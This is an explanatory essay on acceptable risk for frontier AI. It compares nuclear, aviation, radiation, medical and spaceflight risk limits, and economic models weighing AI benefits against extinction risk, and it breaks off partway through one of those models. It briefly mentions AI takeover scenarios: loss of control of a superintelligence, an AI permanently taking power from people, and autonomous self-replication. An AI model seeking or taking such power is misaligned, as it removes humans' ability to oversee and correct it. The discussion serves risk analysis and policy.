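# Acceptable risk in frontier AI, and whether large benefits can justify more of it

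## What it means to accept a technological risk

Acceptable risk is the amount of possible harm that a person, a company or a society will bear to get something it wants. The idea has a long history in engineering and regulation, and it has recently become central to debate about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day. Some of the people who build these models say they could lead to disaster. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has spoken of a 10 to 25% chance of something going badly wrong "on the scale of human civilization". *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites his remark alongside similar warnings from the heads of OpenAI and xAI. The same people also expect very large benefits. Whether such benefits can justify so large a risk is an old question, and physicists faced an extreme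 form of it in 1945.

### The Trinity test and Compton's limit

In 1942 about eight physicists were working at Berkeley on what became the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb. One of them, Edward Teller, asked what the bomb would do to the air. Air is mostly nitrogen, and in enough heat two nitrogen nuclei can fuse and release energy. If that energy heated the neighbouring air enough, the reaction might spread through the whole atmosphere. Hans Bethe, who later headed the project's theoretical division, described the episode in a 1991 interview with the journalist Horgan, in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. Robert Oppenheimer, soon to direct the Los Alamos laboratory, called atmospheric ignition "a terrible possibility" and told his superior, Arthur Compton. Bethe studied the problem and found ignition "incredibly unlikely". According to Nautilus'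 *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, Compton and Oppenheimer feared a German bomb and continued the work while trying to quantify the danger.

The first atomic bomb test, code-named Trinity, took place in New Mexico on 16 July 1945. Hours beforehand, Enrico Fermi jokingly took bets on whether it would destroy the world. General Groves, who commanded the project, disliked this at first, but *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* (2021) quotes his later view that the talk had calmed people's nerves.

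The surviving calculation is an August 1946 report by Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller. They compared the energy that fusing nitrogen would add to a mass of hot air with the energy the air would lose as radiation, assuming the more dangerous value wherever they lacked data. The losses always exceeded the gains. In a passage that Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reproduces, they added that reaching the necessary temperatures would take bombs far larger than any then under consideration. Yet they concluded that the complexity of their argument and its thin experimental basis made "further work on the subject highly desirable".

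In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Häggström (2025) reads that sentence as a doubt that the project's leaders overrode. He sees a parallel in OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, which concluded that the model was "probably" unable to replicate itself autonomously and called for further research. OpenAI released the model anyway. The dates slightly weaken his reading of the earlier case, since Konopinski and his co-authors finished their report thirteen months after the test. Bethe also insisted that the physics had been "absolutely clear" before it.

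Compton's number became public in 1959, when the novelist Pearl Buck described a conversation with him in *The American Weekly*. By her account, he had resolved to stop the project if the calculated chance of vaporising the Earth was above roughly three in a million, and it was slightly lower. When the radiation physicist Horace Dudley repeated the figure in 1975, Bethe replied in print that ignition "is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible", and that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton.

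In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, the physicist Kent (2003) found nothing in the 1946 report from which anyone could derive a probability, so the number cannot have come from there. But as far as Kent could discover, Compton never corrected an article that portrayed him as gambling with the human race, and Kent infers that Compton probably did give the figure. When Kent asked Bethe about it through an intermediary in 2000, Bethe suggested that Compton had made the figure up "off the top of his head", which would mean that Compton did hold the number. In the 1970s Bethe had instead suggested that Buck misunderstood Compton, in which case Compton may never have held it. Three in a million is worthless as an estimate of physical danger, but it is harder to dismiss as second-hand evidence of the risk one senior official thought he could tolerate in a war against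 Hitler. The physicist Max Tegmark has since borrowed Compton's name, and PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests* reports his demand that AI companies calculate a "Compton constant", the probability of losing control of a superintelligent system.

### Terms

Risk is the likelihood of a harm combined with its severity. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) use the word in this sense in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, and consider benefits only when choosing how much risk to accept. The general management standard ISO 31000 defines risk more broadly, as any effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, including good effects. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) give priority to the harm-only sense for systems that can endanger lives. It is also the only sense in which one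 can ask whether benefits justify a risk, because the broader sense already includes the benefits and would count them twice.

A risk threshold is a limit, fixed in advance, on how likely and how severe a harm may be before an activity must change or stop. Compton's three in a million would be one, if he really settled on it before seeing the result. Risk tolerance is the level of risk an organisation actually accepts, whether or not it has written that level down. Some writers treat the two terms as synonyms. *Framing Risk* (2023), guidance from the US standards agency NIST, describes tolerance as a readiness to bear risk to achieve one's objectives. Every developer has some risk tolerance. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) faults a company for calling its acceptable level of risk merely "appropriate", and observes that the company will operate with some tolerance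 regardless.

Kent's own case shows how badly even competent scientists can misjudge what risk is tolerable when nobody has set a threshold. In 1999 a group of physicists reviewed a new particle collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York, after some public worry that it might create a hypothetical form of matter able to consume the planet. They had strong theoretical grounds for thinking this impossible. As an independent check, they noted that cosmic rays have been striking the Moon for 4.5 billion years without destroying it, which puts an upper bound on the risk. Under one set of assumptions the bound was about 1 in 10,000 over the collider's ten-year life, which they said left "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent objected, they withdrew the phrase and declined to say what bound would be acceptable. The true risk was very probably zero, but there was no agreed limit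 against which to check their judgment.

Residual risk is the risk that remains after safeguards are in place, and it is the quantity to compare with a threshold. An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent collapse or loss of human control. Examples would include burning off the atmosphere, or an AI system permanently taking power from people while leaving them alive.

### Two versions of the principle

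The principle in dispute is that large benefits do not by themselves make a high level of technological risk acceptable. In its strong version, some risks are unacceptable whatever the benefits. According to Buck, Compton held something like this view. She quoted him as saying it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to chance the end of mankind, and it is hard to think of a larger benefit than victory in that war. NIST comes close to the strong version when it advises that development and deployment should cease wherever "catastrophic risks are present" until someone can manage them sufficiently, with no exception for useful systems.

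The strong version allows very small risks. Häggström points out that anyone who crosses a street has some tiny chance of setting off a global disaster, since a wrong turn in Sarajevo in 1914 helped to start a world war. He would not object to an AI model with a 10⁻³⁰ probability of ending civilisation. So even an absolutist has to set a limit above zero and justify it.

In the weak version, benefits count, but a large benefit is far from enough to justify a high risk. Google's 2018 AI principles are an example. Where there was a material risk of harm, the company would proceed only if it believed that the benefits "substantially outweigh the risks". Koessler and colleagues call this threshold very vague, because everything depends on how Google puts it into practice.

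A critic can refute the strong version with one convincing case in which a great good warranted a serious chance of catastrophe. To refute the weak version, the critic must show that the benefits of this particular technology are large enough and that there is no safer way to get them. Both sides tend to blur Kent's point that benefits may justify a risk but cannot make it negligible. A developer who argues from benefits has therefore conceded that the risk needs justifying.

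Defenders of the principle give four reasons. First, an existential catastrophe is irreversible, so nobody would be able to learn from the mistake. Second, the benefits may still be available later at lower risk. Kent thought this was true of the Brookhaven collider, where more theory and some cautious preliminary experiments could have tightened the bounds on the risk. Third, the people exposed have usually not consented. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) describes a small precedent from 1942, when Compton approved the first nuclear reactor, under a Chicago football stand, without telling the university's president, because he expected the president to say no. Fourth, risks add up. If a developer accepted a 2% chance of extinction at every release, humanity would have a less than even chance of surviving 35 releases.

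There are three main replies. The first is that people will die if superintelligence is delayed. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Bostrom (2026) likens building it to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal. The second is that advanced AI may reduce other dangers, which is why the computer scientist Scott Aaronson would tolerate up to a 2% chance that it wipes out humanity. The third is that rivals will build it anyway. The same reasoning influenced Compton and Oppenheimer in 1942, and according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, it leaves today's developers "stuck in a collective action problem".

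### Eight thousand expected deaths

One way to see what a small probability of a huge loss amounts to is to multiply the two. Häggström supposes that a new AI model has a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone. With 8 billion people alive,

8,000,000,000 × 0.000001 = 8,000 expected deaths,

which he calls "an awful lot of corpses to build a single technical product on". The 8,000 is an average over imagined repetitions. In the actual world either nobody dies or everybody does. Compton's three in a million would come to 24,000 at today's population.

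Kent had done the same calculation for the collider. A second group of physicists had given 2 in 100 million as their main upper bound on the chance that it would kill everyone, which meant up to 120 expected deaths among the 6 billion people then alive. The head of a safety panel at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, thought it "absurd" to multiply the numbers. Kent defends the calculation by assuming that a community is averse to risk and that losing many lives is at least as bad, per life, as losing one. Under those assumptions, a 2 in 100 million chance of killing everyone is no better than the certain death of 120 people, and he doubts that any government would have authorised a physics experiment that was certain to kill 120 people.

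Häggström is more hesitant, although the arithmetic favours his side. Multiplying a minute probability by an enormous loss reminds him of Pascal's wager, the argument that even a slim chance of infinite reward makes belief in God the best bet. Decision theorists have never agreed on when such multiplication is sound, and it quickly produces extreme results. Bostrom estimates in one case that 10¹⁶ people might yet live on Earth, which turns the one-in-a-million risk into an expected loss of 10 billion lives. With his larger estimates, which assume that humanity spreads between galaxies, even a 10⁻³⁰ chance of extinction means an expected loss of trillions of lives, and anyone who took that literally could not justify even everyday acts such as crossing a road. Häggström therefore gives the expected loss of 8,000 lives "very serious weight" but will not declare the risk forbidden on that basis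 alone, or say how large a benefit would justify it.

His scruple concerns tiny probabilities, so it matters less for AI than it might seem. At the bottom of Amodei's range, 10%, a catastrophe that killed everyone would mean 800 million expected deaths, which is alarming without any Pascalian reasoning. That is an upper figure for the 10%, because Amodei's words also cover outcomes short of extinction. A bigger problem with the calculation is that it leaves out benefits. Under a test that only compared totals, a model with 8,000 expected deaths would pass if it could also be expected to save 20,000 lives. Either version of the principle therefore needs a further reason why deaths that come all at once, with no survivors, weigh more than the same number spread across many accidents.

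### The questions in order

The order of the steps in judging a risk affects the verdict. Kent wanted people to agree on acceptable bounds well before any hazardous experiment, and Koessler and colleagues argue that setting a threshold beforehand guards against motivated reasoning about what is acceptable. Ziosi and colleagues describe a standard sequence in which the criteria also come before the analysis of likelihood and consequences. Someone judging a frontier AI developer would ask questions in roughly the following order.

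1. What limits do regulators already impose on other technologies that can kill bystanders?
2. How large are the benefits, and how much of them would be lost by waiting or by taking a safer route?
3. Who bears the risk, and have they agreed to it?
4. Which harms should the limit cover, and how likely may they be, over one release or over all of them?
5. How large is the residual risk, and how far can anyone trust the estimate?
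6. What has the developer said it will accept, and does its conduct match?
7. If the risk is over the limit, what must the developer do, and does the answer change when its competitors carry on?

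## How nuclear power, aviation and other industries set limits on risk

Regulators have been limiting deadly technologies for decades, and each has had to decide what role benefits should play. In their documents, "benefit" can mean the good that an activity does, such as the electricity a reactor produces, or the good that a precaution does, such as the lives a stronger reactor building would save, which regulators often weigh against the cost of the building. The principle under dispute concerns the first kind of benefit. A regulator may excuse a company from a costly precaution that would save almost nobody and still refuse to let the value of the company's product justify a high risk.

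### Three bands of risk in Britain

Britain has an unusually explicit scheme for setting limits on risk. It grew out of a public inquiry into a proposed nuclear power station, Sizewell B. Sir Frank Layfield, who led the inquiry, recommended in 1986 that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates safety at work, publish guidelines on tolerable levels of risk. He argued that public opinion should underlie them. HSE published guidelines for nuclear power in 1988, and its *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) extended the framework to other industries. HSE still presents the framework as the approach its inspectors use.

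HSE sorts risks into three bands. Risks in the top band are unacceptable. Those in the middle band are tolerable, meaning society will live with them to secure some benefit, as long as the operator keeps them as low as reasonably practicable and reviews them periodically. HSE adds that "tolerable" does not mean everyone would agree to run the risk. Risks in the bottom band are broadly acceptable, and inspectors do not usually ask operators to reduce them further. HSE sets the boundaries between bands by individual risk, the yearly probability that an activity kills a particular exposed person.

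| Boundary | Yearly risk of death |
|---|---|
| Unacceptable for workers | above 1 in 1,000 |
| Unacceptable for the public | above 1 in 10,000 |
| Broadly acceptable for both | below 1 in 1,000,000 |

The lowest figure comes from a comparison with ordinary life. Averaged over a lifetime, a person in Britain has about a 1 in 100 chance of dying in any given year, so an extra one in a million is tiny. The upper limits are generous by comparison. HSE set them with the hardest activities to control in mind, and it admits they "rarely bite". In 1999/2000 the actual death rate was about 1 in 21,000 in construction and 1 in 13,000 in farming, forestry and fishing on land. HSE calls all these figures guidelines, to be read with common sense.

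HSE treats a risk in the top band as unacceptable "whatever the level of benefits associated with the activity". It argues that a pure comparison of costs and benefits places no upper bound on risk, whereas society regards some risks as unacceptable, either because they are too likely to do harm or because the consequences are "too extreme, however small the likelihood". Taken literally, that last phrase is stricter than anything Häggström defends, since he would accept a tiny enough chance of ending civilisation. But HSE attaches no number to the phrase and names no activity that it has banned on that ground.

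HSE also allows an activity in the top band to continue if the operator can reduce the risk, or if there are "exceptional reasons" to retain the activity. HSE does not define the phrase. Its closest example is that emergency services may have to enter the intolerable region briefly while saving lives. It also observes that what people tolerate may differ in peace and war. Someone could argue that an enormous benefit is itself an exceptional reason, but then the rule would forbid very little. The rescue example suggests a narrower reading, limited to brief exposure and an immediate threat to life. Even so, the clause makes HSE's rule a very strong presumption rather than an absolute ban.

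Britain has a clear rule against letting benefits excuse an intolerable risk, but HSE has seldom had to use it. Its few examples of outright bans include 2-naphthylamine, a potent carcinogen that readily turns to vapour, and pottery glazes that contain raw lead. HSE kept these bans partly because manufacturers had safer substitutes, which made the effort of controlling the danger disproportionate. The bans therefore did not require anyone to give up a large benefit that was unavailable by other means.

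### As low as reasonably practicable

An operator whose risk is below the upper limit but still in the middle band must reduce it until the burden of reducing it further would grossly outweigh the benefit. This test, known as ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"), rests on *Edwards v. National Coal Board*, a 1949 case about whether a mine owner should have secured the roof and sides of an underground road. Lord Justice Asquith held that the owner must weigh the risk against the money, time or trouble of removing it, and escapes the duty only by showing a "gross disproportion" between them. Lord Justice Tucker added that the greater the risk, the less weight cost should have. HSE reads the two judgments as a deliberate bias towards safety, with the burden of proof on the owner.

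The size of that bias is easiest to see with numbers. In 2001 HSE valued the prevention of one death at about £1 million. The figure comes from what people will pay for small reductions in risk: if cutting a person's risk by 1 in 100,000 is worth £10 to them, then 100,000 such people would together pay £1 million and could expect to avoid one death. Suppose that a new valve at a chemical plant would prevent 0.02 expected deaths a year for 25 years. Ignoring adjustments for time,

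0.02 × 25 × £1,000,000 = £500,000.

An ordinary cost-benefit test would reject the valve if it cost more than £500,000. Under ALARP, the owner may have to pay several times as much. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for major chemical sites and since withdrawn, mentions a suggested upper multiple of ten, which would raise the limit to £5 million for a plant near the top of the tolerable band. In the intolerable band, the owner must act "almost irrespective of cost". HSE has never fixed a formula for the multiple, so inspectors and companies argue about it case by case.

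In this calculation, HSE does not consider whether an operator can afford a precaution or whether the project would still be viable with it, because a poor company could then run a more dangerous plant than a rich one. It does count production lost as a direct result of the precaution. If several options pass the test, the operator must choose the one with the lowest residual risk, even if another is much cheaper.

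HSE does take account of the value of the activity in rare cases, where a business could not do what it exists to do without a particular dangerous design. HSE then cannot reject the design in order to stop the business, and can only ask how to make it as safe as practicable. ALARP thus governs how a company carries on an activity, on the assumption that the activity itself is worth having. A developer whose risk is above the upper limit therefore cannot justify that risk by how much it has spent on safeguards.

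### Radiation: benefits first, then a ceiling

Radiation protection considers the value of the activity more openly. Most countries follow the recommendations of the International Commission on Radiological Protection, which are based on three principles. The first, justification, requires a new use of radiation to do more good than harm. The second, optimisation, requires the operator to keep exposures as low as reasonably achievable. The third sets a fixed limit on the dose anyone may receive from regulated sources.

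Benefits thus decide whether a practice may exist at all, and afterwards they lose much of their force. A very useful reactor has to respect the same ceiling on a neighbour's dose as a barely useful one. In the United States the yearly ceiling is 50 millisieverts for a worker and 1 for a member of the public. (The sievert measures the biological effect of radiation, and a millisievert is a thousandth of one.)

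According to Pappas (2026), in *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?*, the American version of the duty to push doses below the legal ceiling, known as ALARA, relies on the linear no-threshold model. In this model, the chance of cancer rises in proportion to dose, starting from zero. The link with cancer is clear at high doses, but at low doses it is very hard to tell which cancers radiation caused. If the model is right, no dose is entirely harmless, and the ceiling only marks the point where the risk becomes too high.

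The ceilings are not especially strict when one converts them into risks. A common rule of thumb under the linear model is a 5% chance of fatal cancer for each sievert. A worker who received the full American limit would therefore add about 1 in 400 to the chance of eventually dying of cancer, for every year at that dose:

0.05 sieverts × 0.05 per sievert = 0.0025.

That is two and a half times HSE's upper limit for workers. The equivalent figure for the public is 1 in 20,000, half HSE's limit. Few workers come anywhere near the ceiling, partly because of the duty to go lower.

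Dose limits do not apply to patients having a scan or radiotherapy. The doctor only has to justify the exposure and keep it no larger than the treatment needs. Because the dose is meant to help the patient who receives it, a large benefit can outweigh a large risk without anyone else bearing that risk.

### American nuclear power: goals and a legal floor

The US Atomic Energy Act of 1954 requires "adequate protection" of public health and safety but does not define it. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC's) *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, there was no method for quantifying the danger from the standard type of reactor until 1975. Regulators instead made pessimistic assumptions and relied on several layers of protection. After a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in 1979, an official inquiry told the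 NRC to explain its philosophy of safety more clearly. The NRC adopted its safety goals in 1986 and has not changed them since.

The NRC's safety goals are set relative to the risks people already face. For someone living within a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death in a reactor accident should be at most 0.1% of the risk of dying in all other accidents. For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should be at most 0.1% of the risk from all other causes. The NRC chose 0.1% so that people living nearby would have no special reason to worry. Its current guidance for new types of reactor puts the goals at 5 in 10 million a year for prompt death and 2 in a million a year for fatal cancer. The goal for prompt death is 1/200 of HSE's upper limit for the public, although HSE's figure is the highest risk it will tolerate rather than a goal.

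Engineers cannot easily design to such goals, because a neighbour's risk depends on the wind and on how quickly people leave. The NRC therefore uses simpler measures that stand in for them. The chance of severe damage to a reactor's core should be below 1 in 10,000 a year. If the containment building fails in at most one such accident in ten, then

1/10,000 × 1/10 = 1/100,000

is the yearly chance of a large release. The 1986 policy had proposed something stricter, a large release less than once in a million years of operation. The NRC's staff spent several years trying to define "large" and gave up in 1993, having concluded that any definition would be far more demanding than the health goals it was meant to serve. For existing reactors the NRC later settled on 1 in 100,000 for a large *early* release, one that happens before people nearby have got away.

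These figures apply to one reactor, so a hundred reactors that each just met the core-damage benchmark would together suffer core damage about once a century. The goals also cover death and disease but not contaminated land. After the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan, the staff offered the commissioners a chance to reconsider that omission, but the commissioners chose to update their guidance on cost-benefit analysis instead.

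The value of electricity plays a limited part in the goals. Under a second, qualitative goal, the risk to society should be comparable to or lower than that of competing ways to generate power. The comparison is based on the assumption that people will get electricity from somewhere. The commissioners use the goals to judge whether the regulations as a whole are strict enough. They did not make the goals conditions for a licence because they thought the uncertainties in the calculations were too large.

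The law requires adequate protection, and a court has ruled on whether the NRC may consider cost in deciding what that means. In 1985 the NRC issued a rule on "backfits", orders to modify reactors that already have licences. The rule allowed a backfit only if it would substantially improve safety and the improvement justified the cost. Backfits needed for adequate protection were exempt from this test, but the NRC's explanation of the rule allowed it to consider cost whenever it revised its view of what adequate protection required. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, sued, arguing that the NRC could never consider cost.

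In *Union of Concerned Scientists v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1987), the D.C. Circuit held that the NRC "may not consider the economic costs of safety measures" in setting or enforcing adequate protection. The NRC may consider costs when it requires safety beyond that level, and may even apply a strict cost-benefit test. The court struck down the NRC's rule, and in 1988 the NRC issued a new one that excluded cost from any decision to define, redefine or ensure adequate protection. The D.C. Circuit upheld the new rule.

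The structure resembles HSE's in that regulators must require a minimum level of safety regardless of cost and may weigh cost only when deciding whether to require more. The ruling has two weaknesses as a precedent. It interprets one statute, which Congress could amend. The court also accepted that adequate protection is not absolute protection, and the NRC has declined to define it in general terms, so officials who are barred from considering cost can still be influenced by it when they decide what is adequate.

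### Aviation: one in a billion

In aviation, a failure that would be catastrophic for an airliner must have an average probability of no more than one in a billion per flight hour. This limit is probably the most famous number in safety engineering, and it comes mostly from a rough look at the accident record.

*AMJ 25.1309*, an older European advisory text, gives the reasoning. Historically, the causes that lay in the aircraft and its operation produced about one serious accident per million hours of flight. About 10% of those accidents came from the aircraft's systems, such as its controls or electrics. It seemed reasonable that new designs should do no worse, so all system failures together could cause at most one serious accident per 10 million hours. But nobody can check that total until they have analysed every system on the aircraft. The regulators therefore assumed that an airliner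 has about a hundred possible catastrophic failures and gave each an equal share:

10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

Regulators "assumed, arbitrarily" the figure of about one hundred, according to official wording repeated by Sassofia (2024), an aviation training company. The International Federation of Airworthiness sets out the same division and adds that European regulators plan to apply the result to electric air taxis carrying passengers over crowded areas.

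The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began using such probabilities in 1982, as aircraft were acquiring more systems whose failure could bring them down. According to the FAA's *AC 25.1309-1B*, the main aim was to stop the new systems from making a catastrophic accident more likely. That version of the guidance, issued in August 2024, still describes the probabilities as a supplement to engineering judgement. A designer must also show that no single failure can cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is calculated to be.

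This derivation does not include the benefits of flying, and an airline cannot obtain a looser limit for a more valuable route. The benefits still influence the limit indirectly, because it is based on one serious accident per million hours, the rate at which people were already willing to fly. The method needs a long accident record, which frontier AI does not have. It also limits only the accident rate, so the total can grow as people fly more. At one accident per 10 million hours, a fleet that flies 10 million hours a year will have about one such accident a year, and a fleet ten times larger will have about ten.

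### Accidents that kill many people at once

Individual risk does not measure how many people an accident kills at once. Ten accidents that kill one person each can give every exposed person the same risk as one accident that kills ten. HSE tells its inspectors that society is more averse to the single large accident, and it asks companies to take this into account when they judge whether a precaution costs too much.

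The usual tool for this is the F-N curve. An analyst lists the possible accidents at a site and plots, for each number of deaths N, the yearly frequency F of accidents that kill N people or more. Both axes run in powers of ten. The regulator draws a straight line on the graph, and the site's curve should stay below it. A regulator that is more averse to large accidents draws a steeper line.

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) considers an accident that kills 50 or more people at a major industrial site intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. The limit comes from Canvey Island, a cluster of oil and chemical installations on the Thames. Parliament discussed reports on the danger there, and after some improvements ministers considered it just tolerable. HSE then used that judgement as a standard for other sites. Its withdrawn guidance for chemical plants extended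 the limit to other death tolls along a line with a slope of −1, so an accident with ten times as many deaths had to be ten times rarer.

The Netherlands uses a slope of −2. There, an accident with ten times as many deaths must be a hundred times rarer.

| Deaths in one accident | British line, slope −1 | Dutch line, slope −2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | 1 in 1,000 a year | 1 in 100,000 a year |
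| 50 or more | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 2.5 million |
| 100 or more | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| 1,000 or more | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1 billion |

At a thousand deaths, the Dutch line is 10,000 times stricter than HSE's, though this slightly overstates the difference. HSE's line marks what is intolerable, and operators must still reduce risks that fall in a wide band below it. The Dutch line is a guide value that local authorities may exceed if they can justify doing so. It is therefore the strictest of these limits but also one of the more negotiable, because authorities can take the value of a development into account.

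Regulators disagree about whether deaths in a single accident should weigh more than the same number spread across many. The slope of −2 builds in a strong aversion to large accidents. The British slope of −1 adds roughly none, although HSE tells its inspectors otherwise. The withdrawn guidance reported that recent research had questioned adding a mathematical penalty for large accidents. The guidance favoured counting expected deaths, and HSE at that time did not force companies to reduce risks that were high only for society as a whole. In 1980 the NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards proposed an intermediate approach, with a "risk aversion" coefficient of 1.2 for early deaths. If the coefficient works as an exponent, as is usual, an accident that killed 1,000 people would count as about 4,000 deaths. The committee wanted to give companies a reason to reduce the potential for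 catastrophe, but the NRC left the coefficient out of its final goals.

The Dutch practice therefore supports the view that a catastrophe is worse than the same number of separate deaths, but safety regulators do not all share it. Nobody designed these lines for human extinction, and HSE warns that its own criterion may not be valid even for a burst dam or a crush at a sports stadium.

HSE is stricter still about projects that have not been built. It advises local planners against most new housing near a chemical plant if residents would face a risk of death above 10 in a million a year, a tenth of its general limit for the public. It sets this lower limit because refusing permission for unbuilt houses is cheap compared with making an existing site safer. A regulator that follows this logic will want to examine a dangerous project before its developers have spent their money.

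### Medicines and spaceflight

Some regulators do let benefits justify high risks. Drug regulators are the clearest case, because they mainly ask whether a medicine does its intended patients more good than harm. For example, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved natalizumab, a treatment for multiple sclerosis, in 2004. The manufacturer withdrew it a few months later, after some patients developed a rare brain infection that often kills or disables. The estimated risk was about 1 in 1,000, higher than a British factory may impose on its neighbours. In 2006 the FDA allowed the drug back, under a programme that required patients to enrol and learn about the danger.

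Crewed spaceflight is allowed more risk. NASA required the companies that carry astronauts to the International Space Station to keep the chance of losing the crew below 1 in 270 for a 210-day mission. A single flight at that level carries almost four times the risk that HSE allows a worker in a whole year, though it is still safer than the space shuttle, which lost its crew on two of 135 flights. The FAA, which licenses commercial launches, limits the risk to each individual bystander on the ground to a one in a million chance of death or serious injury per launch. The permitted risk for the crew is therefore about 3,700 times that for a bystander, even though the rocket and the benefits are the same.

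The main difference is that astronauts chose to go and get something they value in return, whereas people under the flight path neither chose the risk nor get anything they value for bearing it. This probably also explains why HSE's limit for workers is ten times looser than its limit for the public, and why patients have no dose limit. Consent has its own difficulties, but it is a factor in all of these cases. None of them supports imposing a 1 in 270 risk on strangers on the grounds that a technology is useful.

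The ability to correct a mistake also matters. Doctors could stop giving natalizumab within days, study the patients who had fallen ill, and bring it back with better safeguards. NASA grounded the shuttle fleet after each loss and investigated. Weighing benefits against risks works fairly well in medicine because errors harm a limited number of people and others can learn from them afterward.

### Did strict nuclear limits cost lives?

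The most serious criticism of limits that ignore benefits comes from nuclear power. If strict rules make reactors more expensive, utilities build fewer of them and burn more coal, and coal smoke kills people. The climate scientists Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen estimated in 2013 that nuclear power had prevented about 1.8 million deaths from air pollution by replacing fossil fuels. On this view, each reactor that regulation stopped led to deaths that nuclear regulators did not count.

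Under HSE's rules, a railway operator does not have to consider whether higher fares would push passengers into cars, which are more dangerous, because it does not control that choice. HSE adds that it would be proper for the government to consider it. This division of labour is sensible, but it works only if somebody in government does the calculation. HSE also concedes that a fixed limit on risk can lead officials to plan for unrealistic worst cases and to spend disproportionately on safety.

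American regulators considered coal when they designed their goals. In 1980 the advisory committee estimated that pollution from a coal-fired plant would kill between 10 and 200 people for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours, a little more than a large reactor produces in a year. It proposed that a reactor should cause no more than 10 delayed cancer deaths for the same output, and aim for fewer than 2. The upper limit therefore equalled the lowest estimate for coal. When the NRC completed the policy in 1986, some committee members wanted to require that nuclear power be safer than its competitors. The NRC kept the weaker wording, under which comparable risk is enough.

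The objection is therefore stronger against the detailed rules than against the limits. Around 1990 the NRC found that a sample of plants was safer than its health goals required, which, it said, "may or may not reflect excessive conservatism in regulations". The head of its reform task force had complained in 1985 that past backfits had cost consumers billions of dollars and in some instances may have made plants less safe. Others thought the agency was too lenient. The inquiry into Three Mile Island found that the earlier backfit rule had not made the NRC examine systematically whether older plants needed improving. It is also hard to establish how many reactors regulation prevented, because slowing demand for electricity, high interest rates and badly managed construction stopped many projects too.

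A limit on one technology can still increase total deaths if people switch to something more dangerous, so whoever sets the limit should find out what they will switch to. This argument supports nuclear power because nuclear power is less risky than coal. It doesn't support a technology that is riskier than the alternatives and is defended for its other benefits. The argument for nuclear power also compares two death rates that researchers can estimate from experience, which is a much firmer basis than a forecast of what a new technology might do.

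The US government moved toward the critics' position in May 2025, when President Trump signed an executive order on reform of the NRC. The order directed the agency to adopt "science-based radiation limits" and to consider the economic and national-security benefits of nuclear power alongside safety when it licenses reactors. An executive order cannot amend the Atomic Energy Act, so the Act's requirement of adequate protection remains.

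The NRC then proposed in 2026 to abolish ALARA. McDermott (2026), in *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation*, reports that the dose limits would stay the same. Facilities would no longer have a general duty to keep doses below those limits by as much as they reasonably could. They would instead follow a "graded approach", with stricter measures as workers' doses approached the limit. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, said the agency was "just removing the ambiguity" and that designers of small new reactors could move faster as a result. The Energy Department had already stopped using ALARA. In July the NRC expected to finish the rule within months, and at the end of August it was still preparing to do so, according to Brumfiel (2026) in *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule*.

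The proposal's effect depends on the disputed science of low doses. The NRC maintains that its limits are well below the levels associated with health effects. If that is correct, reducing doses further would do very little good. If the linear model is correct, a worker at the limit faces a yearly risk of about 1 in 400, and the proposal would remove the general duty that has helped to keep doses far below the limit.

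## Weighing large benefits against a chance of catastrophe

Safety regulators usually deal with benefits of a familiar size, such as electricity or cheap flights. Some supporters of advanced AI expect far more from it, including cures for most diseases and much longer lives, and they argue that people would also die without these benefits. A few economists and philosophers have tried to calculate how high a risk of extinction such benefits could justify. Their answers range from about 1 in 100,000 to 97%, and a few assumptions account for most of the difference.

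### What faster growth is worth

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2023) imagines an AI that raises everyone's consumption by 10% a year, about five times the usual American rate. Each year of use also carries a 1% chance that it kills everyone. Society has to decide how long to keep using it.

Jones values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, roughly six times what an average person consumes in a year. The expected loss of life from another year of using the AI is therefore equivalent to 0.01 × 6, or 6% of a year's consumption. Using the AI for that year is worthwhile because it raises consumption by 10%. But as people get richer, an extra dollar matters less to them and they put a higher dollar value on a year of life. They should stop using the AI when a year of life is worth ten times their yearly consumption, because the expected loss then equals the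 gain.

How soon they reach that point depends on the utility function, the formula that turns consumption into well-being. If today's average American consumption counts as 1, two of the versions Jones considers are:

- logarithmic: u(c) = 6 + ln c
- bounded: u(c) = 7 − 1/c

The logarithmic and bounded versions both give a well-being of 6 today. In the logarithmic version, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, without limit. In the bounded version, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, so well-being never exceeds 7. Economists measure this difference as curvature, which is 1 for the logarithmic version and 2 for this bounded one. At a curvature of 3, well-being levels off even faster.

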